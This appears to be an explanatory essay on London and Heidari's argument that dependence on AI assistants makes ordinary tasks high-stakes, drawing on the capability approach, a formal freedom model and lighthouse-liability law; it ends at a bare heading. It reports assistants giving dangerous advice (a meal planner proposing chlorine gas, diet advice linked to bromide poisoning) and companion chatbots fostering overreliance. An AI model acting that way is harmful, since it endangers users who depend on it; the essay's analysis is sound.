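# Reliance on AI assistants as a source of high stakes: why dependence makes people vulnerable to an assistant's faults

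## The claim that reliance itself raises the stakes

An AI assistant advises a person or acts for them, usually through ordinary language and across many tasks. Some assistants only answer questions. Others plan and carry out sequences of actions for the user, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) examines this kind. The provider, the company that runs the assistant, can change, restrict or discontinue it. So a person who builds daily life around an assistant depends on something that can fail and that someone else controls.

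In *Beneficent Intelligence*, a 2023 preprint published in *Minds and Machines* in 2024, the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari, both of Carnegie Mellon University, argue that when someone relies on an AI system for things that matter enough to their life, the reliance by itself makes the interaction high-stakes. In their view, this can be true even when the task is as ordinary as making dinner.

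### An older adult and a meal planner

London and Heidari give the example of an older adult in early cognitive decline who finds it harder to plan the week's meals, buy the right ingredients and avoid buying the same item repeatedly. These difficulties also affect the person's budget, health, and enjoyment of eating and having people round. London and Heidari imagine an AI system that draws up a healthy, appetising meal plan within the person's means, makes sure the ingredients are in the house and helps with the steps of cooking. Whether or not this person enjoys cooking, they need to manage it to stay independent.

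Several groups are trying to build such systems. Chan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from Designing Context-Aware Meal Preparation Assistance for Older Adults*, worked on a design for people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis recorded more than 100 people, with and without self-reported cognitive decline, as they completed a task. According to WashU's *AI ‘CHEF’ could help those with cognitive declines complete home tasks* (2026), the team then combined models that recognise human actions on video with an algorithm that detects steps done out of order. London himself is part of AI-CARING, a US government-funded research institute that develops assistants for older adults.

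Suppose the older adult lives alone and has used a meal planner for a year. One week the plan includes a dish that clashes with her medication, and she no longer catches such mistakes. The system might also order everything twice, so that her money for the month runs out early. It might go down for three days, or the provider might move meal planning to a more expensive subscription. Each of these is a fault, meaning any way an assistant fails the person relying on it: a wrong output, a wrong action, an outage or a harmful change to the service. Gabriel and colleagues report that in 2023 a New Zealand supermarket's AI meal planner recommended a recipe for chlorine gas and sandwiches of ant poison and glue, though they add that users often provoke such outputs with partly adversarial prompts.

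How much a fault hurts her depends on her fallback, which is whatever would do the job if the assistant failed: her own skill, another person or another service. Five years earlier she could have cooked from memory during an outage, but that skill is now fading, which is why she took up the assistant. Other people may have to step in, and in the United States this mostly means family. AI-CARING's *Research Projects* page explains that people with mild cognitive impairment do not qualify for subsidised care facilities, so relatives often have to provide the care. Three days without the planner are a nuisance if a daughter can come round, but if nobody can, she may go without proper meals for that time.

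### The capability approach in words

London and Heidari describe what is at stake for this person in terms of the capability approach, which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. It holds that neither possessions nor satisfaction reliably shows how well off someone is. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the approach in a 1979 lecture, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed it into a theory of justice.

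Sen's standard example is a bicycle. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains, a bicycle is a resource, and getting around is a functioning, something a person manages to do or be. A bicycle gives most people mobility, but it gives none to someone without legs, even if they find it delightful. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, point out that a bicycle is far more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert. Writers in this tradition use the term conversion factors for the personal, social and environmental circumstances that affect whether a person can convert a resource into a functioning.

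Options also count, even when a person doesn't use them. Someone who is fasting may be as short of food as someone who is starving, but could choose to eat. The option also has to be real. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a citizen who has the legal right to vote but only a formal freedom to do so, because the nearest polling station is 200 kilometres away and she has no means of transport.

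London and Heidari also use the idea of basic capabilities, which are abilities so general that everybody needs them to form and pursue any plan of life. They adopt Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, affiliation with other people and control over one's environment. (Sen and Nussbaum each use the phrase more narrowly, Sen for what a person needs to escape serious deprivation and Nussbaum for the innate equipment from which more advanced abilities grow.) London and Heidari define a person's real freedom as the set of ways of living open to them that keep them above a minimum on every basic capability.

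The other idea is the life plan, which consists of the considered goals and values that make up a person's own idea of a good life. Two people with the same real freedom can want to use it in quite different ways. London and Heidari contrast a writer who wants long quiet hours at a computer with someone who works only for the money and cares most about camping and fishing. A life plan also differs from what a person happens to want at the moment, so a gadget can please its owner without advancing their life plan.

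In these terms, the older adult's groceries and money are resources, and eating well is a functioning. Cognitive decline has damaged her ability to use those resources to eat well, and the assistant fills the gap. Ratti and Graves describe AI tools in general as "bottlenecks for our functionings". The description fits here because, if the assistant stops, she still has food and money but can no longer reliably turn them into dinner.

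### The argument in six steps

London and Heidari make their argument in a single paragraph, alongside a formal model of freedom and benefit.

1. A context is high-stakes when something restricts or threatens a person's real freedom or their ability to pursue their life plan.
2. A person who relies on an AI system for functions critical to that freedom or that plan is especially vulnerable to the system's faults.
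3. This vulnerability is itself a threat to their real freedom or life plan.
4. So relying on an AI system for such functions creates a high-stakes context.
5. As AI systems become more capable and spread through more of life, people's dependence on them grows.
6. So it matters more and more that these systems work.

The word "critical" limits the claim. London and Heidari discuss a voice-controlled speaker that plays music without its owner having to find a phone. For most people this is a small convenience, and they would lose little if the speaker broke. Speaking to Carnegie Mellon University, London similarly asked how many people had bought an Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and no longer used it. People can stop using such a device without loss, so they do not depend on it in the relevant sense of relying on something for what matters without an adequate substitute.

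"Work" in the last step also means assisting the user, not just staying switched on. London and Heidari write of systems "functioning as assistive systems", and by assistance they mean help that improves a person's real freedom or advances their life plan. A meal planner that never crashed but steered its user towards whatever the supermarket wanted to clear would not be working in this sense.

### Stakes that depend on the person

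London and Heidari define high stakes only by what happens to a person's freedom and plans. Their paradigm cases are sickness, disability, ageing and natural disasters, which are close to the fields people usually consider high-stakes, such as diagnosis, criminal sentencing and disaster relief. But under their definition, even an AI system in a field that people consider low-stakes, such as shopping or recipes, can be high-stakes for one user and trivial for another. A student who lets a meal planner choose dinner can order a pizza when it fails. A medical chatbot likewise involves little risk for someone who consults it out of idle curiosity and does nothing with the answer.

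There is now some evidence that the same advice can be harmless to one person and dangerous to another. In *HearsayBench*, Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) applied Sen's approach to 15 AI models. They wrote 400 requests for help as if from people whose circumstances rule out the usual options, such as refugees without papers or domestic workers who cannot legally leave an employer. The requests hint at those circumstances without stating them. "Go to the police" is ordinary advice for most people, but a stateless person who follows it may risk detention. An AI judge, which the team checked against people from the regions concerned, scored the replies from 1 to 5. Every model scored lower on whether the person could act on the advice than on whether the model had understood the situation. The gap averaged 24%, although it was only 5% for the best model. No model averaged above 3.1 for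 the safety of its advice.

The test covers single replies, so it does not measure dependence. But it suggests that a provider cannot tell how much is at stake from the topic of a request, and a regulator cannot tell from a product's field. On London and Heidari's account, both would need to know who is asking, what that person will do with the answer, and what that person would otherwise rely on.

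### Misalignment as misplaced reliance

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that its users or developers intend. London and Heidari propose a different account, centred on reliance. In their view, misalignment includes cases where people are "induced to rely on" a system, which makes them vulnerable to it, even though it can't or doesn't treat them as agents with their own lives to lead, leaves them with less real freedom, or gets in the way of their considered life plans.

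On this account, a system can do exactly what its developers built it to do and still be misaligned, because it can be wrong to persuade people to rely on a system that is unfit for that reliance. For example, a provider might market a simple recipe generator to people with dementia as a way to go on living alone. This would be misalignment even if every recipe were sound. *Position* (2024), a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the related view that truthful systems aligned only with human intent are not enough, and that developers may need to optimise explicitly for preserving people's long-term agency. Both proposals judge alignment partly by what happens to the user, but only London and Heidari's treats the invitation to rely on the system as part of the failure.

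But the word "induced" excludes the many people who come to depend on an assistant without anyone urging them to. London and Heidari's positive account of alignment would cover them, since it includes ensuring that people rely only on systems capable of advancing their freedom or well-being. That is a lot to ask of a provider, who often doesn't know what a given user has stopped doing for themselves.

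### The contested steps

The definition of a high-stakes context is largely a choice of terms, and a reasonable one. The conclusion that reliance creates such a context follows if the two steps before it hold, but most of the philosophical problems are in those two steps.

Whether reliance makes a person especially vulnerable depends on what her situation would be without it. Before she had the assistant, the older adult was exposed to her own worsening lapses, so the assistant may have replaced a large exposure with a smaller one. London and Heidari can accept this, since they claim that her life now depends on the system working, which is true even if she is better off than before. But then the fact that her reliance is "high-stakes" cannot by itself be a reason against it.

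The example also makes the claim hard to test. The paper already lists ageing as a high-stakes condition, so this person was in a high-stakes context before she installed anything. A better test is the small-business owner, an example the paper uses for another purpose. This owner uses generative AI to build web pages, write marketing material and adapt management software, and faces no threat at the outset. If the business is central to the owner's life plan, and the owner comes to run it through an assistant that they could not replace, then any new stakes come from the reliance.

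London and Heidari do not state the step from vulnerability to threat, which is probably the weakest in their argument. Being exposed to a harm is not obviously the same as being under threat of it. Nearly everyone in a city depends on the water supply, but it would be odd to call each glass of water a high-stakes interaction. One could accept the comparison and reply that running a water supply is a high-stakes business, and that engineers treat it as one because so many people have no substitute. On that reading, the argument is more about the care that providers owe than about the danger users face on an ordinary day.

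The philosopher John Alexander's version of the capability approach offers another reply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a disabled woman who can go out whenever she likes because friends and volunteers always help. Alexander would say that she still lacks something, because her mobility depends on other people's goodwill when it should rest on her own rights and powers. If he is right, depending on a provider's goodwill restricts a person's freedom even before anything goes wrong. This argument applies to a provider that might raise prices or withdraw the service, but much less to software bugs, because nobody intends them.

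London and Heidari predict that dependence will grow as systems improve and spread, but they give no data. Gabriel and colleagues make the same prediction because assistants are more general than earlier tools, so people will probably rely on them for essential daily tasks across many areas of life. London and Heidari's model cannot settle whether the prediction is right. It describes competent adults at the moment they interact with a system and leaves out how abilities change over the years, so it cannot represent a user who gradually forgets how to cook. Their example also fits the model poorly, since it involves a person in cognitive decline, who may not remain a competent adult for long.

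## Real freedom and what makes an interaction high-stakes

London and Heidari took most of the notation for their formal model from Sen. The notation is simpler than it looks, and each symbol can stand for something in the older adult's kitchen. London and Heidari hope the model will give ethicists and engineers a shared vocabulary, but they warn against turning it into software that checks compliance automatically. The scores later in this section therefore only illustrate the logic.

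### From groceries to possible lives

In London and Heidari's model, *x* is the list of resources a person has, such as money, housing, and food. Information and AI systems that the person can buy also count as resources. Because people can exchange some resources for others, by spending money or by borrowing from a library, the model also includes *X*, the set of all resource lists within a person's practical reach.

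What someone can do with resources also depends on their personal characteristics, *c*, and social conditions, *s*. Personal characteristics can be physical, such as strong legs, which make a two-storey house a safe place to live, or acquired, such as being able to read. Social conditions include roads, shops and libraries, as well as norms, such as the clothes an employer expects. London and Heidari added *s* to Sen's notation.

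Finally, *f* is a pattern of use, meaning one way of using what one has. The same groceries can become a week of plain suppers or a single dinner party. Together these give

b = f(x; s, c)

where *b* lists the functionings that result. It describes a way of living: how well the person eats, how often she sees friends, whether she decides her own day.

When making a choice, a person can pick among the resource lists in *X* and among patterns of use, but she cannot change *c* or *s*. The set of all the ways of living that these combinations make available to her is *Q*, which London and Heidari call her freedom. They do not apply their criteria to the life she then picks from this set.

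In the model, the meal planner is a new item in *X*. It makes up for a weakness in *c*, because the older adult can now turn groceries into regular meals without planning them herself. Its faults also enter the model, since an outage removes the planner from *X* and wrong advice gives her bad information to work from.

### A minimum on every capability at once

*Q* contains miserable lives as well as good ones, so we learn little from its size. For example, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Sen reports his view that wiping out malaria in a region expands the capability of the people there, although it gives them no extra option and removes one, living with malaria.

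London and Heidari therefore score each way of living on the basic capabilities. The function *r(b)* gives the level a person would reach on each of them (ten numbers, if one uses Nussbaum's list), and *θ* gives the minimum acceptable level on each. Real freedom, *Q\**, is the part of *Q* that reaches every minimum:

Q* = all b in Q for which r(b) ≥ θ on every basic capability

A surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. London and Heidari intend this, and they object to representing well-being as a single number because that implies that enough of one thing can always make up for the loss of another. The person also needs a single way of living that reaches all the minimums at once. Having one possible life in which she is healthy and a different one in which she is in control is not enough.

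The minimum is the same for rich and poor people and in rich and poor societies. It varies only with *c*, to allow for disabilities so profound that a person could not reach the usual level on some capability. This fits a little awkwardly with assistive technology, because whether a level is out of someone's reach depends partly on what assistants exist, yet London and Heidari do not let *θ* vary with resources.

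London and Heidari justify having a minimum by arguing that people who disagree about the good life still share an interest in being able to form, pursue and revise a plan for one. Ratti and Graves report that Nussbaum's version of the approach appeals to dignity, protecting freedoms so central that a life without them falls short of it. Both justifications support protecting people's freedom to live above the minimum without requiring them to use it.

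### The best plans available

A person's values determine *v*, which scores each way of living on the goals that matter to her. If those goals are her career and her family, each way of living gets two scores. When one life scores higher on career and another scores higher on family, *v* ranks neither above the other. A way of living drops out only if another in *Q* is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Those that remain form *M(Q, v)*, the set of undominated life plans. There may be many, and it is up to her to choose among them.

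London and Heidari reserve *v* for considered values and put all other preferences into a separate function, *u*. For example, a preference for signing a form with a mechanical pencil rather than a wooden one belongs in *u*.

They then state two conditions that any morally permissible interaction has to meet:

1. If *Q\** was not empty before the interaction, it must not be empty afterwards.
2. For every plan that was in *M* before the interaction, the person must still have available something at least as good by her own values.

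An "interaction" here is any way in which the actions of another person or an AI system change someone's *X*, *c* or *s*. The definition includes people who never use the system, such as a job applicant whose CV a screening program rejects. It covers withdrawing a service as well as offering one.

Condition 1 is deliberately weak. An interaction can reduce *Q\** from a thousand ways of living to one and still satisfy it. London and Heidari accept this because people sometimes give up options in return for a benefit, and because the minimum is not meant to measure how well someone's life is going. Condition 2 rules out many of the losses that Condition 1 allows. Most people's plans depend on their health and other basic capabilities, so *M* usually lies inside *Q\**, and a single failure will often violate both conditions.

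### The meal planner with invented scores

Suppose we consider only two basic capabilities, health and control over one's surroundings, and each needs a score of at least 5. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Way of living | Health | Control over surroundings | Reaches both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, without the assistant | 4 | 6 | No |
| In residential care | 7 | 3 | No |
| At home with the assistant | 7 | 7 | Yes |
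| At home with a daughter's help | 6 | 5 | Yes |

If we leave the daughter out for now, the older adult has two options without the assistant. She can live alone, where she runs her own home but eats too badly to stay well, or move into residential care, where she eats well but has little say over her day. Neither life is acceptable in London and Heidari's model, because each falls below one of the two minimums, even though each life's scores add up to 10, the same total as the minimums. The assistant makes possible the only life in *Q\**, at (7, 7), so a fault that takes the assistant away leaves *Q\** empty.

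Now suppose she has a daughter who can help. The daughter can't come every day, and meals happen when she is free, so this life scores (6, 5). When everything works, *Q\** contains two ways of living. The same software fault now removes only one of them, so the older adult can still reach both minimums and Condition 1 holds.

The fault may still do her a serious wrong. If one of her goals is to manage without her daughter, no life still open to her is as good as the one she had, so Condition 2 fails. London and Heidari's definition of a high-stakes context is also looser than Condition 1. It covers any restriction on real freedom, including a reduction from two acceptable lives to one, and they don't say how large the restriction has to be. The clearest threshold is emptying *Q\**, which they treat as a serious moral wrong in itself.

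*A Model for the Capability Approach* (Parikh, 2025) measures what a service is worth to someone as the best outcome she can reach with it minus the best she can reach without it. A new bus route is worth little to a person with a car, and the assistant is likewise worth less to an older adult who has a daughter to help her. The measure requires a single value for each outcome, so this example uses the lower of the two scores. Without a daughter, the assistant raises the older adult's best result from 4 to 7, a gain of 3. With a daughter, it raises the result from 5 to 7, a gain of 2. These gains are fairly similar, but comparing her results with the minimum shows that an outage takes her below it only if she has no daughter. A provider would need to know this when deciding whose service to restore first.

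In Parikh's account, one person's actions can also affect how well another is doing, as when a mother worries because her daughter has walked to an ice cream shop alone. London and Heidari's scores cover only the person being assessed. The scores (6, 5) therefore leave out whatever the daughter who cooks gives up, and a fallback that depends on someone else's time can look less burdensome than it is.

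### A test for critical dependence

London and Heidari's claim concerns functions that are "critical" to a person's real freedom or life plan, but they don't formally define "critical". A test can be inferred from their model, though they don't propose it. The test applies Conditions 1 and 2 to the loss of the assistant, by working out *Q\** and *M* again for the person's current situation without it. She depends on the assistant critically if *Q\** was non-empty and is now empty, or if some plan in *M* no longer has anything at least as good to replace it.

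For an outage or a cancelled service, the right comparison is between having a working assistant and having none. For wrong outputs and actions, the comparison should be between a working assistant and a faulty one, because dangerous advice can leave a person worse off than no advice.

The speaker that plays music on a spoken command rightly fails the test for most owners. It adds to *Q* a way of living in which the owner can start a song while washing up. If it breaks, the owner loses that option, but *Q\** is no emptier and the best plans available are as good as before. London and Heidari call this a weak benefit, since it improves the owner's life only according to *u*. They add that almost any product gives somebody a weak benefit, so sellers can easily suggest, deliberately or not, that the benefit is more meaningful than it is. The result depends on *c*, however. For someone who cannot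 use their hands and calls for help through the same speaker, its failure could empty *Q\**.

The small-business owner's case shows how stakes can be high while the minimum is secure. Suppose the owner has savings and could easily find a job, so *Q\** is in no danger. The owner cares about two things, the success of the business and time with the family. The scores below are again invented, this time on *v*, with business success listed first. With AI tools, the owner can reach (8, 6). Without them, the owner can either work nights to keep the business going, at (8, 2), or shrink it, at (4, 6). Closing it and taking a job would give (0, 7) with or without the tools.

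While the tools work, *M* contains two plans, (8, 6) and (0, 7), because (8, 6) dominates (8, 2) and (4, 6). If the tools fail, *M* contains three: (8, 2), (4, 6) and (0, 7). The owner now has more undominated plans but is worse off, because none of them is at least as good as (8, 6) on both goals. Condition 2 fails and Condition 1 holds.

But the same case shows a problem with the life-plan part of the test. Suppose the tools had raised the owner only from (7.9, 6) to (8, 6). Losing them would still leave the owner with no option as good as before, so the owner would count as critically dependent on something that hardly matters. This happens because the life-plan part, unlike real freedom, has no threshold. London and Heidari can exclude trivial benefits by assigning them to *u*, but a slight improvement in something the owner cares about deeply belongs to *v*. Anyone who uses the test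 has to judge how large a loss must be to count, because the model doesn't specify it.

A harder case is the person who knowingly lives below a threshold. London and Heidari describe someone who is free to take time off and enjoy a hobby but works longer hours than society requires because the job is fulfilling. A life like that can belong to *M* and lie outside *Q\**. It does not make the context high-stakes by itself, because the person could live differently, just as someone who is fasting could eat. Respect for the person's plan in fact counts against forcing them to rest. (London and Heidari allow that society may forbid some very dangerous choices, such as climbing steep mountains without safety gear, if it can meet the conditions for justified paternalism.)

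Suppose now that this person lives somewhere remote and neglects their health, and that an assistant offering medical advice is the only way they could get care if they changed their mind. They never use it, and the provider shuts it down. Their daily life stays the same, but *Q\** is now empty, and the life they had chosen is the only one available to them. By this test, then, a person can critically depend on something they never use. It is less clear whether this counts as reliance. If the person moved there because the assistant existed, they acted on the expectation that it would work, and London and Heidari's argument applies. If they had never thought about the assistant, they have lost a freedom without having relied on anything.

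### Back where she started

One objection is that when the meal planner fails, the older adult is back where she was before she had it. She can still live alone at (4, 6) or in residential care at (7, 3), as she could then. It seems odd to call a product high-stakes because losing it returns people to life without it.

Lawyers have long argued over what a helper owes to someone they had no duty to help. Waisman (2024), in *Making Things Worse, Failing to Make Things Better*, argues that a person who volunteers to protect someone from an existing danger should generally be liable for carelessness only if it makes the danger greater than it would have been without help. Waisman allows one exception, for a rescuer who takes charge of someone in an emergency and then acts in bad faith. By analogy, a provider whose meal planner merely stops has failed to make things better and should not be liable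 for that.

The contrary view appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). In October 1951 a tug towing a barge of fertiliser ran aground on Chandeleur Island, and seawater did more than $62,000 of damage to the cargo. The owners said that the island's lighthouse had gone dark because of a loose connection, and that the Coast Guard had not checked the light for more than three weeks. The court held, by five votes to four, that they could sue the government if this was true. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there. But once it did so and "engendered reliance" on the light, it had to take due care to keep the light working and, if it went out, to notice and either repair it or warn people.

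The two positions are closer than they look. A captain who knows that an island has no lighthouse will steer well clear of it or slow down, but one who expects a light may take a dark horizon for open water. For the second captain, a failed lighthouse is worse than no lighthouse, so the case could meet Waisman's standard too. American courts use a rule that covers both possibilities. The Kansas Courts' *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream Dairy Store* states that someone who undertakes to protect another person, paid or unpaid, is liable for physical harm caused by carelessness if the carelessness increased the risk or if the other person was harmed because they relied on the undertaking.

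The answer to the objection is therefore that people who rely on something usually don't stay where they started. The older adult may have given up alternatives. Suppose that a neighbour used to cook for her, which gave her a life at (5, 5), exactly at both minimums. Once she has the planner she tells the neighbour not to bother, and the neighbour moves away. If the planner then fails, she is left with (4, 6) and (7, 3), and *Q\** is empty although it was not empty before she installed anything. (Fallbacks can also decay without anyone giving them up, as cooking skills do.)

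People also make commitments. The older adult might turn down a place in residential care that will not come up again, which removes (7, 3) as well. The business owner might sign contracts that the business could not fulfil without the tools. When the tools fail, the owner is left with the old business and new debts.

An assistant may also leave someone worse off than they would have been without it. In August 2025 a medical journal published the case of a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced the salt in his diet for three months with sodium bromide he had bought online. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he arrived at an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. The evidence of ChatGPT's role is thin, because the doctors could not verify the exchange, according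 to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. But if his account is right, the advice left him worse off than if he had kept eating ordinary table salt.

Live Science reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms, which tell users not to rely on its output as a sole source. In *Indian Towing*, Justice Reed's dissent noted that navigators had also been warned that the lighthouse was an "unwatched light", but the majority still held that the Coast Guard owed them due care. The case does not settle what effect a disclaimer has for an AI assistant, since the dispute was mainly about how to read a statute. But it suggests that telling people not to rely on something may not remove the duty of care when the thing is there for people to rely on.

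Despite these replies, the objection is right about a user who gave up nothing, committed herself to nothing and received no bad advice before the assistant stopped. The stakes can still be high for her, because they depend on how much worse off she would be than she is now. A ventilator is high-stakes even though its failure only returns the patient to their condition without it. But the objection does weaken the claim that her reliance created the stakes. As with the ventilator patient, her condition mostly created them, and the assistant was holding off a danger that already existed. London and Heidari's conclusion is better supported for people whose reliance has changed what they would otherwise do.

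### People who were already below the minimum

Condition 1 has a gap, which London and Heidari acknowledge in a footnote. The condition applies only if *Q\** was non-empty before the interaction. In the original example, the older adult has no daughter or neighbour, so her *Q\** was empty until she got the assistant. Condition 1 therefore doesn't limit what the assistant does to her on the day she installs it, even though such products are meant for people like her.

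For these cases, London and Heidari require at minimum that the interaction not further impede the person's access to basic capabilities. Condition 2 also still protects her, because it concerns the best plans in *Q*, and she has some even when *Q\** is empty. Neither requirement gives clear guidance about trade-offs between capabilities. A monitoring system might improve her health from 4 to 6 but, by reporting everything she does to her family, reduce her control from 6 to 4. This moves her health above the minimum and her control below it. The system has impeded her access to one capability and improved her access to the other, and London and Heidari don't say how to weigh the two. If she values her privacy more than her health, Condition 2 may forbid the system. If she values both and would not rank one above the other, it forbids the system unless she can still live as she did before.

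Whether an outage violates Condition 1 also depends on what counts as a single interaction. If installing the assistant is one interaction and the outage is another, the outage takes her from a non-empty *Q\** to an empty one and violates the condition. If the whole episode is one interaction, she begins and ends with an empty *Q\**, so the condition never applies. London and Heidari's definition seems to permit both readings. They say the choice of time span is ethically significant but leave it for others to discuss. Much of the starting-point objection depends on this choice, because people who think the outage wrongs her are measuring from the day before it, while those who disagree are measuring from the day before she bought the assistant.

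Measuring from the day before the outage oddly gives the provider of a better product a stricter duty. A provider whose assistant raises her to (7, 7) becomes subject to Condition 1 and violates it by withdrawing, but a provider whose mediocre assistant only raised her health from 4 to 4.5 can withdraw without violating it, because she never got above the minimum. The same is true of lighthouses under *Indian Towing*, where the Coast Guard would have owed the tug nothing if it had never put a light on the island.

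### Limits of the model

The model is a snapshot of a person's options, so it does not include how long a failure lasts. An hour without the meal planner between lunch and dinner harms nobody's health, but three weeks without it might put the older adult in hospital. Whether an outage empties *Q\** therefore depends on how long a period of life we take each *b* to describe.

London and Heidari also hold *c* and *s* fixed at the time of choice, though they know that both change. Practice builds skills and age erodes them, and a person can join a campaign to change local conditions or move to another town. To follow such changes, one would have to list the person's options again each month and compare the results.

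Finally, the model has no place for probabilities. It treats a meal planner that breaks down every week the same as one that breaks down once in ten years, provided that a breakdown would leave the user in the same position. This matters for the step from vulnerability to threat, which London and Heidari leave unstated. The model can show that the user would fall below the minimum if the assistant failed, but calling that a threat also requires at least a rough idea of how likely the failure is.

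## Reliance, dependence, trust and vulnerability

London and Heidari use "rely", "dependency" and "vulnerable" within two sentences without distinguishing them. That does little harm in everyday speech, but a person can rely on an assistant without depending on it, and a person who knows exactly how reliable it is can still be stuck when it stops working. London and Heidari's argument and the remedies apply differently to these two people.

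### Use, reliance and overreliance

Using an assistant only means giving it something to do, while relying on it means acting on the expectation that it will work. If the older adult asks her meal planner for ideas and then cooks what she would have cooked anyway, she has used it without relying on it. She relies on it once she shops from its list. People can also rely on an assistant before they use it. A traveller who leaves her phrasebook at home because her phone can translate is already relying on the translation app.

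Overreliance means relying on a system more than its performance warrants. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mismatch between a user's trust and what the system can do. According to *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026), research on AI-assisted decisions often uses a simpler test, which counts accepting a wrong output as overreliance.

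That test is convenient in an experiment, but it judges a person by how one answer turned out. Suppose a meal planner gets 999 recipes in 1,000 right, and someone who never checks it receives the bad one. She may have just been unlucky. Whether she relied on it too much depends on how much harm a bad recipe could do, since an error rate that is fine for choosing a soup may be far too high for checking food against medication. A user is well calibrated if she relies on the assistant about as much as its performance warrants for the task.

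### Emerson on dependence

Calibration concerns how good the assistant is. Dependence also concerns what else the person has. The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, wanted to correct a habit of calling people "powerful" as if power were a personal trait like height. He argued that power belongs to a relation between two parties, and that it rests on dependence:

P_ab = D_ba

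Here P_ab is A's power over B, and D_ba is B's dependence on A. In Emerson's account, B's dependence rises with how much B has invested in goals that A helps to achieve, and falls as B becomes able to achieve those goals elsewhere. He left the exact function open as an empirical question, so the definition specifies the direction of each effect but not its size.

How available an alternative is depends partly on how hard it is to use. Emerson gives the example of an employee who could work elsewhere. Other jobs make the employee less dependent on the current employer, but they reduce that dependence less if they require a long daily commute. In the same way, the older adult becomes less dependent on her meal planner when her daughter moves in next door, even if she uses it just as often. The change is much smaller if the daughter lives two hours away.

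The definition implies that the weaker party can become less dependent by wanting the thing less or by finding another source. Emerson distinguishes both from getting used to the other party's demands. Someone who has got used to her provider's price rises suffers less from them, but the provider can still raise the price again, and she is no more able to refuse than before.

Emerson's idea that wanting something less reduces dependence fits badly with London and Heidari's account. If the older adult stops caring whether she eats properly, her dependence on the planner falls by Emerson's definition, but her health is just as exposed. London and Heidari would still count the planner as critical, because basic capabilities matter whether or not a person currently wants them. The simplest repair is to measure dependence by how much something matters to a person's basic capabilities or life plan,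 instead of how much she wants it, and to keep Emerson's point about alternatives. A person then depends on a system when she relies on it for something that matters and losing it would harm her because she has no adequate substitute.

### Emotional and material dependence

A system can be hard to give up because a person is attached to it or because they would lose something practical by leaving. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call these emotional and material dependence in *The Code That Binds Us*. They place emotional attachment on a spectrum. At the harmless end, it resembles a child's attachment to a toy. At the other end, the user finds it very difficult, or even impossible, to part with the technology.

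Their example of material dependence is a visually impaired person who could register for a healthcare programme that helps people find their way around cities. The person decides not to, because their AI assistant already does this and they expect it to continue.

The user's decision in this example depends on two beliefs, that the assistant navigates well and that it will still be there later. Studies of calibration test beliefs like the first. The second is about a company's plans, and someone can judge directions very well and have no idea whether the product will survive the year. Nothing in the example suggests that the user is fond of the assistant or overrates its directions.

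Manzini and colleagues do not specify the details that determine how dependent the decision leaves the person. If the programme accepts new people at any time, losing the assistant might mean a difficult week. If it has a year-long waiting list, the person could spend a year going out only when somebody can come along, even though their use of the assistant would look the same in both cases.

Emotional and material dependence can overlap. Manzini and colleagues count companionship among the basic needs that assistants may come to serve, and the list of capabilities that London and Heidari adopt includes affiliation. If somebody's only regular conversation is with a chatbot, the problem is both their attachment to it and the lack of anyone else to talk to. The two kinds of dependence don't always occur together, since another user may adore a chatbot and have plenty of friends.

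Conversation records are a poor guide to which of these is true. Nguyen and colleagues studied 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of the companion services Character.AI and Replika. They looked for behaviour associated with emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces the user's autonomy. Such behaviour appeared at least once in 63.2% of the histories, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Observable harm to the user or the user's relationships appeared in 10.5% of the histories. But the histories would not show harm or friendships that a user never mentioned to the chatbot.

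### What trust adds

The visually impaired user expects the provider to keep the service going. If the service stopped, they would have a different kind of complaint depending on whether they had trusted the provider or only relied on it.

People rely on many things they do not trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the examples of a chair, which could collapse, and the weather, which could suddenly turn cold. Relying on these things exposes a person to harm, but most philosophers who write about trust would not call it trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trusting someone means counting on them to act out of goodwill, whereas mere reliance can rest on fear or accident. She wrote that trusting "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed."

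*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later writers mostly kept the idea of betrayal from that sentence and dropped the idea of being let down. The dropped idea is useful for AI services. A provider that closes an unprofitable product has not necessarily betrayed anybody, but users who organised their lives around its assurances could reasonably say it had let them down. "Disappointed" seems too weak for that, and better suits reliance on an object such as a chair.

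On Baier's account, people can trust the assistant itself only if it can have goodwill. Manzini and colleagues set aside the debate about AI consciousness and assume that assistants are not conscious, so they can imitate care but cannot feel concern. On that assumption, users rely on the assistant, and if they trust anyone, it is the people who run it. But Manzini and colleagues also warn that an assistant's friendly manner may lead users to think it is on their side. Those users may feel betrayed by the assistant, although on Baier's view it could only have disappointed them.

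People can depend on an assistant they distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust explains that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. A suspicious user who checks every instruction against a second source fits this description. She still depends on the assistant if it is the only way she can get around, just as tenants can depend on a landlord they have never trusted. London and Heidari's argument therefore applies whether or not the user trusts anyone.

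### Vulnerability and what it asks of others

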